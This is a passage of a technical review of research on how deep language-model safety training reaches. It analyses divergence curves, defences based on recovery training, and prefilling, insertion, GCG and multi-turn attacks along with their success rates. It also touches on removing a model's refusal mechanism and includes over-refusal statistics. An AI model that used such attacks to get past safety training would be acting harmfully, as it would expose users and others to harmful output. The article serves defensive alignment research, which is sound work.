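- limits on how sharply the late logits and probabilities can change as the weights change;
- a limit on the size of the loss gradient; and
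- a small step size, which has to shrink as the number of steps grows.

Under these conditions, the late predictions stay within a chosen tolerance of the base model's, and the late tokens' share of the gradient stays small throughout training. For supervised fine-tuning, this explanation applies only to late positions in refusals, because refusals are the only safety text in the loss. Qi and colleagues measured their curve on harmful answers, where the simpler explanation for the small late divergence is that the training data contains no such answers.

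The step-size condition is more restrictive than it looks, because it limits how far the weights can move over the whole of training, and the early predictions depend on the same weights. Take $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a tolerance of 0.1. If the early logits are no more sensitive to the weights than the late ones, the permitted movement can't raise the probability of any first token by more than about 0.12. Turning a base model into one that nearly always refuses takes a rise of roughly 0.9, so the early logits would have to be about eight times as sensitive. The theorem doesn't establish this, since Lyu and colleagues assume that training succeeds at the early positions and prove only that the late ones barely change.

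### Probabilities near one half

Lyu and colleagues also measured how confident base models are. They used 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful response, and recorded the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to each token in the responses. For both kinds of response, the average probability rose sharply over the first few positions and then settled at around 0.5.

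That is far from near-certainty. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the bound on the softmax derivative becomes 1, which every distribution satisfies, so the theorem no longer guarantees that late gradients are small. The average push on a late token's logit is also about 0.5, and the push on an early token can't exceed 1. There are also far more late tokens than early ones. One Llama-2-7B-Chat refusal that Qi and colleagues quote is 325 tokens long.

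Lin and colleagues found probabilities close to 1 late in responses, but they measured them on an aligned model's own greedy output, which is easier to predict than text from another source. The assumption may therefore fit some training data better than others.

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurement supports only a "soft" version of the assumption. They argue that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings share the probability. That is a fair point about whether a model will keep refusing, since a base model can be almost certain to continue a refusal and still be unsure whether the next word will be "help" or "assist". But the supervised gradient depends on the exact word, so late tokens in a refusal can produce sizeable gradients that mostly teach the model how to phrase a refusal it would have continued anyway.

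This weaker account fits the evidence better than the theorem does. It allows predictions for late tokens to change somewhat, as they do in the curve that Bach and colleagues measured. It also implies that most of the change relevant to safety happens in the first tokens, which determine whether a base model refuses or complies. The early preference signal that Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in DPO data is consistent with this.

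### Does the gradient fade with position?

Bach and colleagues also trace shallow alignment to weak gradients at late positions, but they attribute the weakness to position itself. They define the strength of the training signal at position $t$ as

$$\left\|\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right\|_2$$

and give two reasons why it should fall as $t$ grows. Later tokens depend on a longer context, which they say dilutes the gradient as it passes through the model's attention layers. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the weights that matter for early positions receive gradient from many terms of the loss. They apply this to supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO alike.

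Bach and colleagues don't report measuring this quantity. Their evidence, the falling divergence curve and a count of tokens that the base model still favours, shows the outcome of training but not its cause. The quantity can be measured, since Qi and colleagues recorded gradient sizes by position when they fine-tuned an aligned model on harmful examples.

The proposed mechanism, in which gradients fade with position, is also doubtful. In training, the earlier tokens are fixed text, and the loss at position 200 is computed directly from the model's output there, through the same number of layers as at position 1. The same weights serve every position. Pretraining uses the same kind of loss, and base models predict later tokens better than early ones, which would be surprising if gradients inevitably faded with position.

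In Lyu and colleagues' account, the gradient depends on how predictable a token is, so an unexpected token should produce a strong gradient wherever it appears, whereas in Bach and colleagues' account, even an unexpected token should produce a weak gradient if it comes late enough.

The refusal-prefix result supports the shortcut and the soft form of autoregressive consistency, because both depend on the base model continuing to refuse once it has started. It is not evidence for a decay with position, since forcing an opening involves no training and so no gradients. Recovery examples are a better test of that idea, because they place an unexpected refusal well inside a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues found that training on them increased the divergence at later positions.

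## What can the divergence curve miss or misread?

A rise in late divergence, such as training on recovery examples produces, does not prove that safety is deeper, because a model with high divergence could refuse nearly always or never. Low values are more informative because they limit how differently the aligned model can behave from its base model.

### What a low value rules out

Suppose a harmful answer has already begun, and let $P$ and $Q$ be the probabilities that the aligned and the base model give to each possible continuation of $n$ tokens. As with whole responses, the chain rule for KL divergence lets us add up the per-token values along the aligned model's own text:

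$$D = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\,[d_j]$$

Here $d_j$ is the per-token divergence at the $j$-th new token, given what the aligned model has written up to that point. Pinsker's inequality turns the total into a limit on behaviour. For any event $E$ that the continuation settles, such as whether it is harmful,

$$|P(E)-Q(E)| \le \sqrt{D/2}$$

Ten tokens at 0.001 nats each add up to 0.01 nats, so the two models' probabilities of continuing harmfully can differ by at most $\sqrt{0.01/2}$, or about 0.07. If the base model continues harmfully 90% of the time, the aligned model must do so at least 83% of the time. Ten tokens at 0.5 nats each, roughly the level Bach and colleagues reported for late tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, add up to 5 nats, which raises the limit to 1.58. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so at 0.5 nats per token, four tokens are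 enough to make the inequality useless.

The limit also loosens with length, because small values add up. Over 300 tokens at 0.001 nats, it is 39 percentage points.

If we know how often the base model refuses, we can do better than Pinsker. Sorting continuations into refusals and everything else can't increase the KL divergence. So if the base model turns to refusal with probability $q$ and the aligned model with probability $p$,

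$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\le D$$

If the base model recovers from a harmful opening and refuses with probability $q = 0.02$, and the aligned model's total divergence from it over the tokens where it could turn to refusal is $D = 0.01$ nats, then the aligned model's probability of refusing, $p$, can't exceed about 0.043. Refusing 95% of the time would require a total divergence of at least 3.5 nats. Low divergence therefore rules out frequent recovery when the base model rarely recovers, but a divergence of 5 nats is compatible with every value of $p$ from 0 to 1.

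All of this assumes that the aligned model writes the continuation, but Qi and colleagues' published curves follow fixed answers from another model. Pinsker's inequality still limits how much the two models can differ on the next token at each position of such an answer. At 0.001 nats, their probabilities for any group of tokens differ by at most about 2.2 points. That limit doesn't cover what happens once the aligned model picks a word that isn't in the fixed answer. For example, both models might give a 50% chance to each of two next words, only one of which is in the fixed answer. If the aligned model refuses after the other word and the base model complies, the divergence along the fixed answer can be zero even though the aligned model refuses half the time.

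This is unlikely to happen on most of 330 different answers, and prefilling tests would expose it, because in those tests the aligned model writes the continuation itself. A low published curve is therefore good evidence of shallow alignment, though not proof. Measuring the divergence along the aligned model's own continuations of harmful openings would remove the remaining doubt.

Averaging over answers hides little when the average is low. Divergence is never negative, so if the average total is 0.01 nats, at most 1% of answers can have a total of 1 nat or more. High averages are less reliable. An average total of 0.35 nats could come from 3.5 nats on one request in ten and none on the rest, and such a model might recover well on that one request and never on the others.

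### Equal divergence, unequal safety

A high divergence is ambiguous, as an example with invented probabilities shows. At some position after a harmful opening, the base model refuses with probability 0.02 and complies using wording A or wording B with probability 0.49 each. The two trained models below diverge from it by almost the same amount.

| | Refuse | Comply, wording A | Comply, wording B | Divergence (nats) |
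|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 | |
| Model that refuses more | 0.33 | 0.335 | 0.335 | 0.67 |
| Model that only rewords | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.68 |

Per-token divergence can fail to distinguish a model that now refuses a third of the time from one that complies exactly as often as the base model but uses one phrasing more, a common effect of instruction training. Grouping the tokens into refusal and compliance before computing the divergence would separate the two models, giving 0.67 for the first and 0 for the second. In practice, this is hard to do one token at a time because a word like "I" can begin either kind of response.

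Divergence also doesn't show whether training made a model more or less safe. A third model that never refuses at this position, and complies in wording A or B equally often, diverges from the base model by only 0.02 nats, even though training has removed the base model's small chance of refusing.

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small instruction-tuned models on safety reasoning written by stronger models. They sampled eight responses to each harmful request and averaged the divergence between the trained and original models over each response. Unsafe responses had lower averages, which fits the idea that a model reverts to its earlier behavior when it complies. But in the model they plotted, the averages for safe and unsafe responses overlapped heavily.

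Pathmanathan and Huang also tried using the average divergence across tokens to pick the safest of the eight responses. Compared with drawing a single response, this cut the attack success rate by 17% to 32% on three benchmarks, but it also lowered scores by 30% on a mathematics test and 36% on a general knowledge test. Picking the response where the models' internal states differed most at the last token improved safety more and lowered those scores by only 8% and 11%. Pathmanathan and Huang blame the averaging, since only some tokens in a response bear on its safety. The drop in mathematics scores also suggests that the most divergent response is often just a strange one.

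### The choice of text, prompt and comparison model

A divergence curve describes only the text it was measured on. A curve measured on answers that are harmful from the first token to the last doesn't cover Lyu and colleagues' insertion attack, which puts a short harmful passage in the middle of a refusal. A model could have high divergence throughout the fully harmful answers and still continue from the inserted passage. For this reason, Lyu and colleagues argue that depth is not the basic property, and that training should teach a model to break off from harmful text wherever it appears.

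Chat formatting can also produce divergence. Developers train chat models on text with special markers around each turn, but these markers are unlikely to prompt an answer from a pretrained model. Lin and colleagues found that base models given a bare request may repeat the question, invent further questions or add background instead of answering. They got better answers by wrapping the request in a Markdown-style template, and even better answers by adding a system prompt and three example answers. Divergence at the first token therefore depends partly on how the researcher presents the request to the base model. This should matter less further into a response, when the preceding text already shows that an answer is under way.

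Changing the prompt can produce a curve that looks shallow, without any training. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, with and without an extra safety instruction. They measured the divergence between the two along the model's own responses to 500 harmful requests, using a symmetric version of KL. The divergence spiked within the first ten tokens and had faded by about the thirtieth. It was highest on words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Certainly", and on formatting such as the asterisks for bold type. These tokens still stood out after Fu and colleagues subtracted the average divergence at each position, so coming early does not fully explain their high divergence.

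A system prompt can also make the curve look deep. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains a model to assess the user's intent and write down a decision before it replies. The paper compares three versions of the same model: the original, the original with a system prompt asking for this format, and the prompted model after reinforcement learning. Both prompted versions diverged sharply from the original at the first token and stayed apart from it throughout the response. The two prompted versions differ only in training, and the divergence between them built up during the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded.

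The prompted but untrained model looks deeply changed if judged only by its divergence from the original. Yet on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the prompt alone raised the average share of safe responses on five multi-turn attack benchmarks from 59.9% to between 60.5% and 66.3%, depending on which of two prompts Ma and colleagues used. Training raised it above 90%. The prompt helped Qwen3-8B more, from 46% to about 72%, so the sustained divergence came with a large safety gain in one model and a small one in the other.

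The usual comparison with a pretrained model also picks up the effects of instruction training. One remedy is to measure a second divergence curve on harmless text. *SAVeR$^2$* does this and reports that its safety training produced high, sustained divergence on safety data and very low divergence on general data. If the training had mainly changed the model's style, both curves should have risen. This control doesn't catch a change of style that appears only in replies to harmful requests, such as longer, more elaborate refusals.

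The other remedy is to replace the pretrained model in the comparison. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) compares against "abliterated" models, which are chat models whose safety guardrails have been removed. Its safety training also starts from these models, so the difference between the two models comes entirely from that training. The table shows how much the meaning of a divergence value depends on which models are compared.

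| Study | Comparison model | What the difference reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Pretrained base model | Instruction and safety training together |
| Kumar and colleagues | Chat model with safety removed | The new safety training |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | Instruction-tuned model before safety reasoning | The safety reasoning data |
| Ma and colleagues | Same model and prompt, before reinforcement learning | The reinforcement learning |
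| Fu and colleagues | Same model without a safety instruction | The instruction alone |

Several of these papers call the comparison model the "base", but only the comparison model in the first row is a pretrained model. Values from different rows aren't comparable, and neither are values computed against a mismatched base, as in part of Bach and colleagues' analysis. Outsiders can't compute any of these curves for most closed models, because the developer publishes neither the base model nor full next-token distributions.

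### Tokens that the base model favours

KL divergence reduces differences across the whole vocabulary to one number, so Bach and colleagues looked for the tokens behind it, those to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. On harmful answers, the most frequent of these tokens were punctuation, formatting, special tokens and common words, few of them harmful in themselves. Bach and colleagues interpret these tokens as signs that safety training was incomplete and left some of the base model's tendencies in place.

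Tokens that the base model favours more than the aligned model does must exist wherever the two models' distributions differ. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so if training raises the probability of some tokens, it has to lower that of others. Even a model that had learned to refuse perfectly would have plenty of these base-favoured tokens, including every word that opens a compliant answer. Their presence shows only that the models differ, which the KL divergence had already shown. The detection procedure also picks a fixed number of tokens with the largest gap between the two models' logits, so it returns the same number however similar the models are.

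Bach and colleagues' decoding experiment is better evidence. At each step of a response from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they lowered the logit of every base-favoured token $v$ by

$$\alpha\,\big(\text{logit}_{\text{base}}(v)-\text{logit}_{\text{aligned}}(v)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This is a form of contrastive decoding, which generates text from the difference between two models. For a penalised token, the new logit is $(1+\alpha)$ times the aligned model's minus $\alpha$ times the base model's, so the method takes the change that training made and extends it in the same direction.

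The change reduced the success rate of an attack that fixed the first four tokens of the response from 47.5% to 0.2%. Per-token divergence from the base model had declined from about 1.8 to 0.5 nats over the response before the change, and declined from about 10 to 6 nats after it.

The method increases divergence by construction, since it pushes the output away from the base model. But the fall in ASR suggests that some of the small late divergence in the ordinary model was more than a difference in style. It pointed towards refusal, though too weakly to change what the model usually wrote, and amplifying it was enough to stop the attack.

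The results don't show that raising divergence makes a model safer in general, because Bach and colleagues don't report a control that pushes the output equally far from the base model in a direction unrelated to safety, such as a change of dialect. A divergence of 6 nats also means that the tokens the method picks are typically about 400 times as probable as they were under the base model, so the text may no longer read normally. Scores on most general benchmarks moved by only a point or two, but these benchmarks mostly use multiple-choice or short-answer questions, so they are weak evidence about the quality of long responses. The method also has to run both models at every step, which led Bach and colleagues to build a training method on the same idea.

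### Measuring the harmful text or the refusal

A different approach is to ask how much less probable training has made the harmful answer itself. Kumar and colleagues define suppression at position $t$ of a harmful response as

$$\delta(t)=\ln\frac{u_t}{a_t}$$

where $u_t$ and $a_t$ are the probabilities that the unaligned and the aligned model give to the token there, given the text before it. They average $\delta$ over 200 responses, up to position 128. It needs only the probability of one token from each model, and it has a sign. A negative value means that training made the harmful text more likely, which no KL value can show.

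If the unaligned model had written the harmful text, the average of $\delta$ would be the KL divergence with the two models swapped, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{unaligned}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{aligned}})$. That version is sensitive to text the unaligned model would write but the aligned model no longer would, which is closer to what we want to know about safety.

Suppression still depends on the wording of the harmful text. If the text in the invented example above uses wording A, suppression is 0.38 for the model that refuses more and −0.69 for the one that only rewords, which ranks them correctly. If the text uses wording B, the rewording model gives that token a probability of zero, so its suppression is infinite and it appears perfectly safe.

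Suppression can be large in models that remain vulnerable, as Kumar and colleagues found. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with their curriculum method, compared with 3.3 with ordinary DPO. At 9.0, a typical harmful token is about 8,000 times less probable than under the unaligned model. Prefilling attacks still succeeded 15% to 29% of the time, depending on the model. Evidently, a model can still be harmful in other ways after one particular harmful text has become very improbable.

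The probability of a refusal is probably a more useful measure than divergence of how well a model recovers from a harmful opening. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of refusal tokens placed after a harmful opening in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*. It was much higher in models trained by supervised fine-tuning on recovery examples than in models trained with DPO, where it was even lower than in the original model. On Llama-3-8B, prefilling succeeded 21.0% of the time against the DPO model and 7.1% of the time against the model trained on recovery examples. DPO had made the rejected harmful answers less probable without teaching the model what to write instead.

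The most direct measure of depth is to prefill harmful answers of increasing length and count how often the model refuses. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) does this and finds that refusal rates in existing models fall to near zero as the prefilled answer grows. It also finds that a simple classifier reading the models' internal states could still detect the harm, which no comparison of output probabilities would show. A defence built on it refused nearly 100% of the time after as many as 2,500 harmful tokens. A model with low late divergence may therefore still represent the harm internally, even if that information has hardly any influence on the next word.

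### What would count as prediction

A measure that requires no attack is useful only if it predicts how attacks will turn out. The easiest evidence to get comes from changing one model so that the late part of its curve rises, then finding that attacks succeed less often. Qi and colleagues showed this by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on recovery examples. But this is weak evidence that the curve predicts attack success, because the training rewards refusal after a harmful opening. That would make prefilling attacks harder whether or not divergence was the right thing to measure, so the higher curve and the lower attack success rate may be two effects of the same training. The contrastive decoding experiment has the same limitation.

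A stronger test would take many models trained in different ways, measure each one's curve before any attack, and check whether the ranking matches their attack success rates. No published study appears to have done this. The closest is by Zhao and colleagues, who compared several training methods on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They report that the greater divergence of their best method "strongly correlates with its robustness to prefilling attacks", but give no correlation coefficient. They also measured divergence on the training data, which favors a method trained to refuse after harmful openings.

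A handful of models can't settle the question in any case. With five models, the two rankings would have to match perfectly for the correlation to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Fu and colleagues' results have a similar limitation. They tested a different predictor, the share of harmful requests on which a safety prompt turns an unsafe answer into a safe one. It ranked the results of training perfectly in each of three models, but each ranking contained only three prompts, and three items fall into the right order by chance one time in six. Chance is much less likely to explain a perfect ranking in all three models, but the range of cases is still narrow.

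The models for a larger test exist. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared the safety of 32 open models from 13 families, with between 3 billion and 235 billion parameters. If researchers could match these models with their base models, they would have a large enough sample to detect a moderate correlation.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on another question in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They asked whether one can predict, before training, how teaching a model one value will affect its adherence to others. They trained four base models on 49 separate values, using both DPO and supervised fine-tuning, and compared the effects with each predictor's forecasts. Similarity between written descriptions of the values had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the results. Similarity between the models' internal activations reached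 0.45, against a ceiling of about 0.89 for any predictor of this type. A divergence curve needs to be tested the same way and compared with a simple alternative. The obvious one is the refusal rate after a short harmful prefill, which is also easy to measure.

Transfer to attacks that the training didn't imitate is the hardest standard to meet. Zhao and colleagues' best method cut the success rate of prefilling on Llama-3-8B from 54.7% to 3.4%, but the success rate of multi-turn attacks, which spread a harmful request over a conversation, fell only from 52.1% to 44.7%. The order of the models also changes between prefilling and GCG, so no single ranking of them by depth could be right for both attacks. Against a model defended by altering its internal representations, prefilling succeeded 33.8% of the time, compared with 3.4% for Zhao and colleagues' best model, but GCG succeeded only 4.5%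 of the time, compared with 9.3%.

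## How can safety training be made to reach deeper?

As the extreme case from Qi and colleagues shows, a model can make a harmful answer improbable by blocking only its first token, and still complete the answer once somebody else supplies that token. Training that only lowers the probability of the whole answer can't correct this, because that probability is already zero. Deeper training therefore needs a stricter target. Write $h_{\le k}$ for the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and $h_{>k}$ for the rest. The aim is to keep

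$$\pi(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

low for every $k$, or at least up to some large $k$. Ordinary refusal training works only on $k = 0$.

### Training on recovery examples

Qi and colleagues pursue this target with recovery examples, which they build from triplets $(x, h, r)$ of a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. They cut off the harmful answer after $k$ tokens and append the refusal. The cut often falls mid-sentence, and they add no transition such as "on second thoughts".

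The training minimises

$$\alpha\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] \;+\; (1-\alpha)\;\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The left-hand term, for safety, counts only the refusal's tokens and treats the harmful opening as fixed context, so the model gets no reward for writing harmful text. The right-hand term, for usefulness, covers ordinary instructions $x'$ with ordinary answers $y'$. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and used 16 safety examples and 64 ordinary ones in each batch.

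The prefix length $k$ is 0 half the time, which gives a normal refusal. Otherwise it is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100.

The safety data consisted of 256 triplets, each containing a harmful instruction, a refusal and a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues took most of the instructions from published red-teaming data and made sure none appeared in their test sets. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat generated the refusals, and a copy they had jailbroken by fine-tuning generated the harmful answers. The ordinary instructions came from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and the original model generated the answers. The usefulness term therefore trains the model to keep answering harmless requests as it did before.

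Training ran for 10 epochs, or passes through the triplets, which at 16 triplets per batch is only 160 updates. Those updates used 2,560 safety examples in total, counting repeats. About half had a harmful opening, so each prefix length came up about 13 times.

Lyu and colleagues' point about predictable tokens may explain why so little training was enough. The first token of a refusal is unlikely partway through a harmful answer, so it produces a large gradient wherever the answer is cut off, and most of the learning probably happens on that token.

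### The effect on the curve and on usefulness

Qi and colleagues measured how far the retrained model diverged from the pretrained Llama-2-7B on the same harmful answers as before. At later positions, the divergence was much higher than it had been for the original chat model. The test answers came from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo and responded to instructions not used in training, so the increase was not just the result of memorising training text.

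The rise in divergence is still close to what the loss optimizes. The divergence at position 30 of a harmful answer depends on what the model predicts after 29 harmful tokens, and recovery examples train exactly that prediction. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a higher curve doesn't show that a model is safer, so they also ran attacks, which succeeded much less often against the retrained model.

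They checked usefulness on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Open-ended answers, as a win rate against an older OpenAI model | 51.8 | 49.5 |
| MMLU | Knowledge across academic subjects | 46.3 | 46.6 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 38.3 | 39.6 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 25.5 | 25.2 |
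| HumanEval | Programming | 11.7 | 11.5 |

Most of these changes are small, but the AlpacaEval drop of 2.3 points is several times the reported uncertainty of 0.3 to 0.4. AlpacaEval is the only one of the six benchmarks that scores open-ended answers, where a change in how the model writes is most likely to show.

The model's AlpacaEval win rate fell as the amount of recovery training grew. It was 50.9% with prefixes of up to 5 tokens, and 50.7%, 50.1% and 49.5% when Qi and colleagues raised the maximum to 25, 50 and 100. The win rate also fell with the share of safety examples that had a harmful opening, from 51.2% when a quarter of them did to 48.7% when all of them did. Even in that last case, where the safety data contained no ordinary refusals, the model gave no harmful responses to plain HEx-PHI requests. Ordinary refusals seem to matter less for safety on plain requests than one might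 expect, probably because the model had already learned to refuse such requests.

None of the six benchmarks tests whether the model now refuses harmless requests, but *Any-Depth Alignment* provides some evidence from a version of Gemma-2-9B trained on recovery examples. That version refused 12.8% of the prompts in XSTest, which sound dangerous but aren't, compared with 14.0% for the original model. Recovery training doesn't seem to have made that model more cautious.

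Qi and colleagues couldn't add recovery examples to Llama 2's original safety training because Meta hasn't published the data and process it used. Instead, they retrained the already aligned model, an approach they call "inherently sub-optimal". Their result shows that a developer can deepen a finished model's safety alignment with little extra training, but not how much depth the same examples would add during a full alignment process, where far more data and later rounds of RLHF could weaken their effect.

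### Recovery in reinforcement learning

*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes a method for training models to recover from harmful openings, which they get little practice at in RLHF. Before training, a weakly aligned model writes reasoning that goes along with each harmful request. For half of the alignment prompts, the method starts the output of the model being trained with the first 500 words of this reasoning. The model continues from there, and the reinforcement learning objective applies only to the tokens it writes itself.

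The method also covers harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse. For these, the inserted reasoning comes from a deliberately over-cautious model, and the model being trained has to recover by helping. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples only train the model to switch to refusing, and only ordinary instructions are used to balance them.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) introduces DeepRefusal, a supervised training method that combines harmful openings with random removal of the "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activations that drives refusal. The model has to learn to refuse even when its usual mechanism for doing so is missing. This trains for depth both in the response and in the network, but the divergence curve shows only the combined effect on the output.

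### Preference training in stages

Kumar and colleagues strengthened the suppression of harmful text at later tokens without using any recovery examples. Their method, Staged-Competence, keeps the DPO loss but reorders the data and changes the reference model.

To order the data, they have the starting model answer each prompt and compare its answer $\hat{y}$ with the safe response $y^+$ and the unsafe response $y^-$ in the training pair. The comparison uses embeddings $e$, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning:

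$$m = \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^-})$$

A high $m$ means the model already answers much like the safe response, so the pair is easy. Kumar and colleagues sort the pairs from easy to hard, split them into three equal groups and train on one group at a time. Within each group, training begins with the easier pairs and gradually adds harder ones. After each stage, the trained model becomes the reference for the next.

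The change of reference may matter more than the ordering. In DPO, $\Delta$ is the amount by which the model has shifted its preference towards the safe response, relative to the reference copy. The gradient from each pair is scaled by $1 - \sigma(\beta\Delta)$, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as $\Delta$ grows. Kumar and colleagues found that ordinary DPO suppressed unsafe tokens by an average of 3.3 nats at positions 20 to 100. That adds up to about 267 nats over those 81 positions, so with their $\beta$ of 0.1 the gradient from a typical pair is almost zero. Updating the reference resets $\Delta$ to zero and $1 - \sigma(\beta\Delta)$ to 0.5, so the model can move further away from unsafe text.

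With the staged method, average suppression at positions 20 to 100 rose to 9.0. Summed over the response, suppression was about three times as large as with ordinary DPO, and the increase appeared at almost every position. The method has three stages, so we would expect about this much suppression if each reset allowed a similar amount of movement. Kumar and colleagues instead credit the fresh, harder examples at each stage for the jumps they saw in training. Their suppression curves cover only ordinary DPO and the full method, so we can't separate the two explanations. A curve for Curri-DPO, an earlier method that also updates the reference but shuffles the pairs within each stage, would help to separate them.

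The extra suppression had little effect on the models' usefulness. Their scores on MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, were within about three points of those from ordinary DPO, and they refused almost none of the harmless requests in XSTest.

The data may account for part of the improvement, but not for the difference between the methods, because both used the same pairs. Kumar and colleagues had a model check two popular preference datasets and found that many labels were useless for safety training. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred responses were themselves unsafe, because annotators had only picked the safer of two responses. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe. DPO on the unfiltered pairs would often have trained the model towards harmful text or away from harmless text.

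Staged training has the same weakness that Zhao and colleagues found in ordinary DPO. Both make harmful text less likely but don't show the model how to switch to a refusal partway through a response. That may be why prefilling still worked fairly often against these models, even though they suppressed harmful text very strongly.

### Targeted completion

Bach and colleagues designed a training method called targeted completion to build their contrastive decoding into the model's weights, so that the base model doesn't have to run alongside it. The loss combines a penalty on tokens that the base model favours with a distillation term, which trains the model to imitate a teacher.

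At each position in a harmful answer, the method finds the 100 tokens whose logits in the base model most exceed their logits in the aligned model. It then penalises the square of each of these tokens' logits in the model being trained. This penalty pulls the logits towards zero, which makes tokens with high logits less likely but can make tokens with negative logits more likely.

The strength of the penalty is meant to adapt to how incomplete the safety training is at each position. It is

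$$\alpha = 0.01 \times \Big(1 + 2\,\frac{|\mathcal{B}_t|}{|\mathcal{V}|}\Big)$$

where $|\mathcal{B}_t|$ is the number of base-favoured tokens and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the size of the vocabulary. If the count covers only the 100 tokens that the detection step returns, the fraction for Llama 2 is always 100 out of 32,000, and the penalty barely adapts at all. It could vary more if the count covers every token that the base model favours, but the detection algorithm in the paper returns only the top ones.

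The teacher is a mixture of the two models' logits:

$$\text{logits}_{\text{teacher}} = 1.2 \times \text{logits}_{\text{aligned}} - 0.2 \times \text{logits}_{\text{base}}$$

The method amplifies the difference between the aligned model and the base model by 20%, which is the same operation as contrastive decoding at a low strength. Bach and colleagues used the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, with answers, for the penalty, and they used school mathematics problems for the distillation.

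Across four Llama and Qwen chat models, scores on five benchmarks of general ability changed by at most 1.2 points. Prefilling attacks became less effective against all four models, but still worked 44% of the time against Qwen-2.5-7B.

The evidence that targeted completion raises the divergence curve is indirect. Bach and colleagues plot a raised curve for contrastive decoding, but they don't plot one for a model trained with targeted completion. They report that base-favoured tokens became more frequent after this training in all four models, and they take this as confirmation that the penalty worked. That is reasonable, since lowering a token's probability makes it more likely that the base model gives it a higher one. But they had introduced these tokens as a sign of incomplete safety training, and by that standard their method would have left the models' safety training less complete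 than before.

### How deep is deep enough?

Qi and colleagues' training prefixes stop at 100 tokens, which is an arbitrary limit. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that models trained on recovery examples refused less often as the harmful opening grew, and only about 40% of the time at 500 tokens. It concludes that recovery training only moves the point of failure further into the response. One alternative it proposes, which needs no training, is to insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn about every 100 tokens and check whether the model then refuses.

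How deep safety training needs to reach also depends on where the harmful opening comes from. An attacker who prefills 500 tokens of harmful text needs a source for them. *Any-Depth Alignment* created its test material by fine-tuning a GPT model until it complied with every harmful request, with answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens. Someone who already has such a model has little need to attack another one, unless the target is much more capable. Recovering late in a response matters more when the model writes the long opening itself, for example after a jailbreak prompt has got it past the first few tokens.

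Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) look for a theoretical answer in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*. They treat a language model as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. This is valid if a state means all the text in the model's context, though the number of states is then extremely large. Some states contain harmful text and others contain refusals. A model counts as safely aligned if its chance of ever reaching a harmful state is below some small $\varepsilon$.

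The analysis assumes that a refusal is absorbing, meaning that once the model has entered a refusal it never leaves. Kao and colleagues then ask how training could bring a model close to this ideal. They represent training as a series of shrinking nudges to the chain's probabilities. If $Q_0(r,r)$ is the initial probability of staying in refusal state $r$, then after $T$ steps it is

$$Q_T(r,r) = Q_0(r,r) + \alpha \sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t B(r,r)$$

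where $\alpha$ is a learning rate, $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that shrinks each nudge, and $B$ sets the direction of the nudges. Their theorem states that the refusal becomes absorbing to within a tolerance $\delta$ if

$$T > \frac{\log(\delta(1-\gamma))}{\log \gamma} - 1$$

and $\alpha$ is above a threshold that depends on $Q_0$ and $B$.

In Kao and colleagues' worked example, the model initially stays in the refusal state with probability 0.7. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the theorem requires at least 65 steps and an $\alpha$ above 0.08. But with $\alpha = 0.081$, the value they choose, the calculated probability of staying exceeds 1 after about six steps and approaches about 1.5. They handle this by rescaling the values in their numerical experiments. The theorem is therefore better read as an illustration that repeated nudges can make a refusal persist than as an estimate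 of how much training a real model needs.

Kao and colleagues' result also doesn't give a depth in tokens, so developers couldn't use it to choose between prefixes of 100 and 500 tokens. They call the position of the refusal the "safety depth" and give a formula for the largest depth that training can secure, but in that formula the depth is only a label on a state. The required number of steps is the same for every label, and the required $\alpha$ depends on the initial probabilities for that state, which nobody knows for a real model. Their claim that securing one depth also secures the shallower ones holds only if the threshold for $\alpha$ rises with depth.

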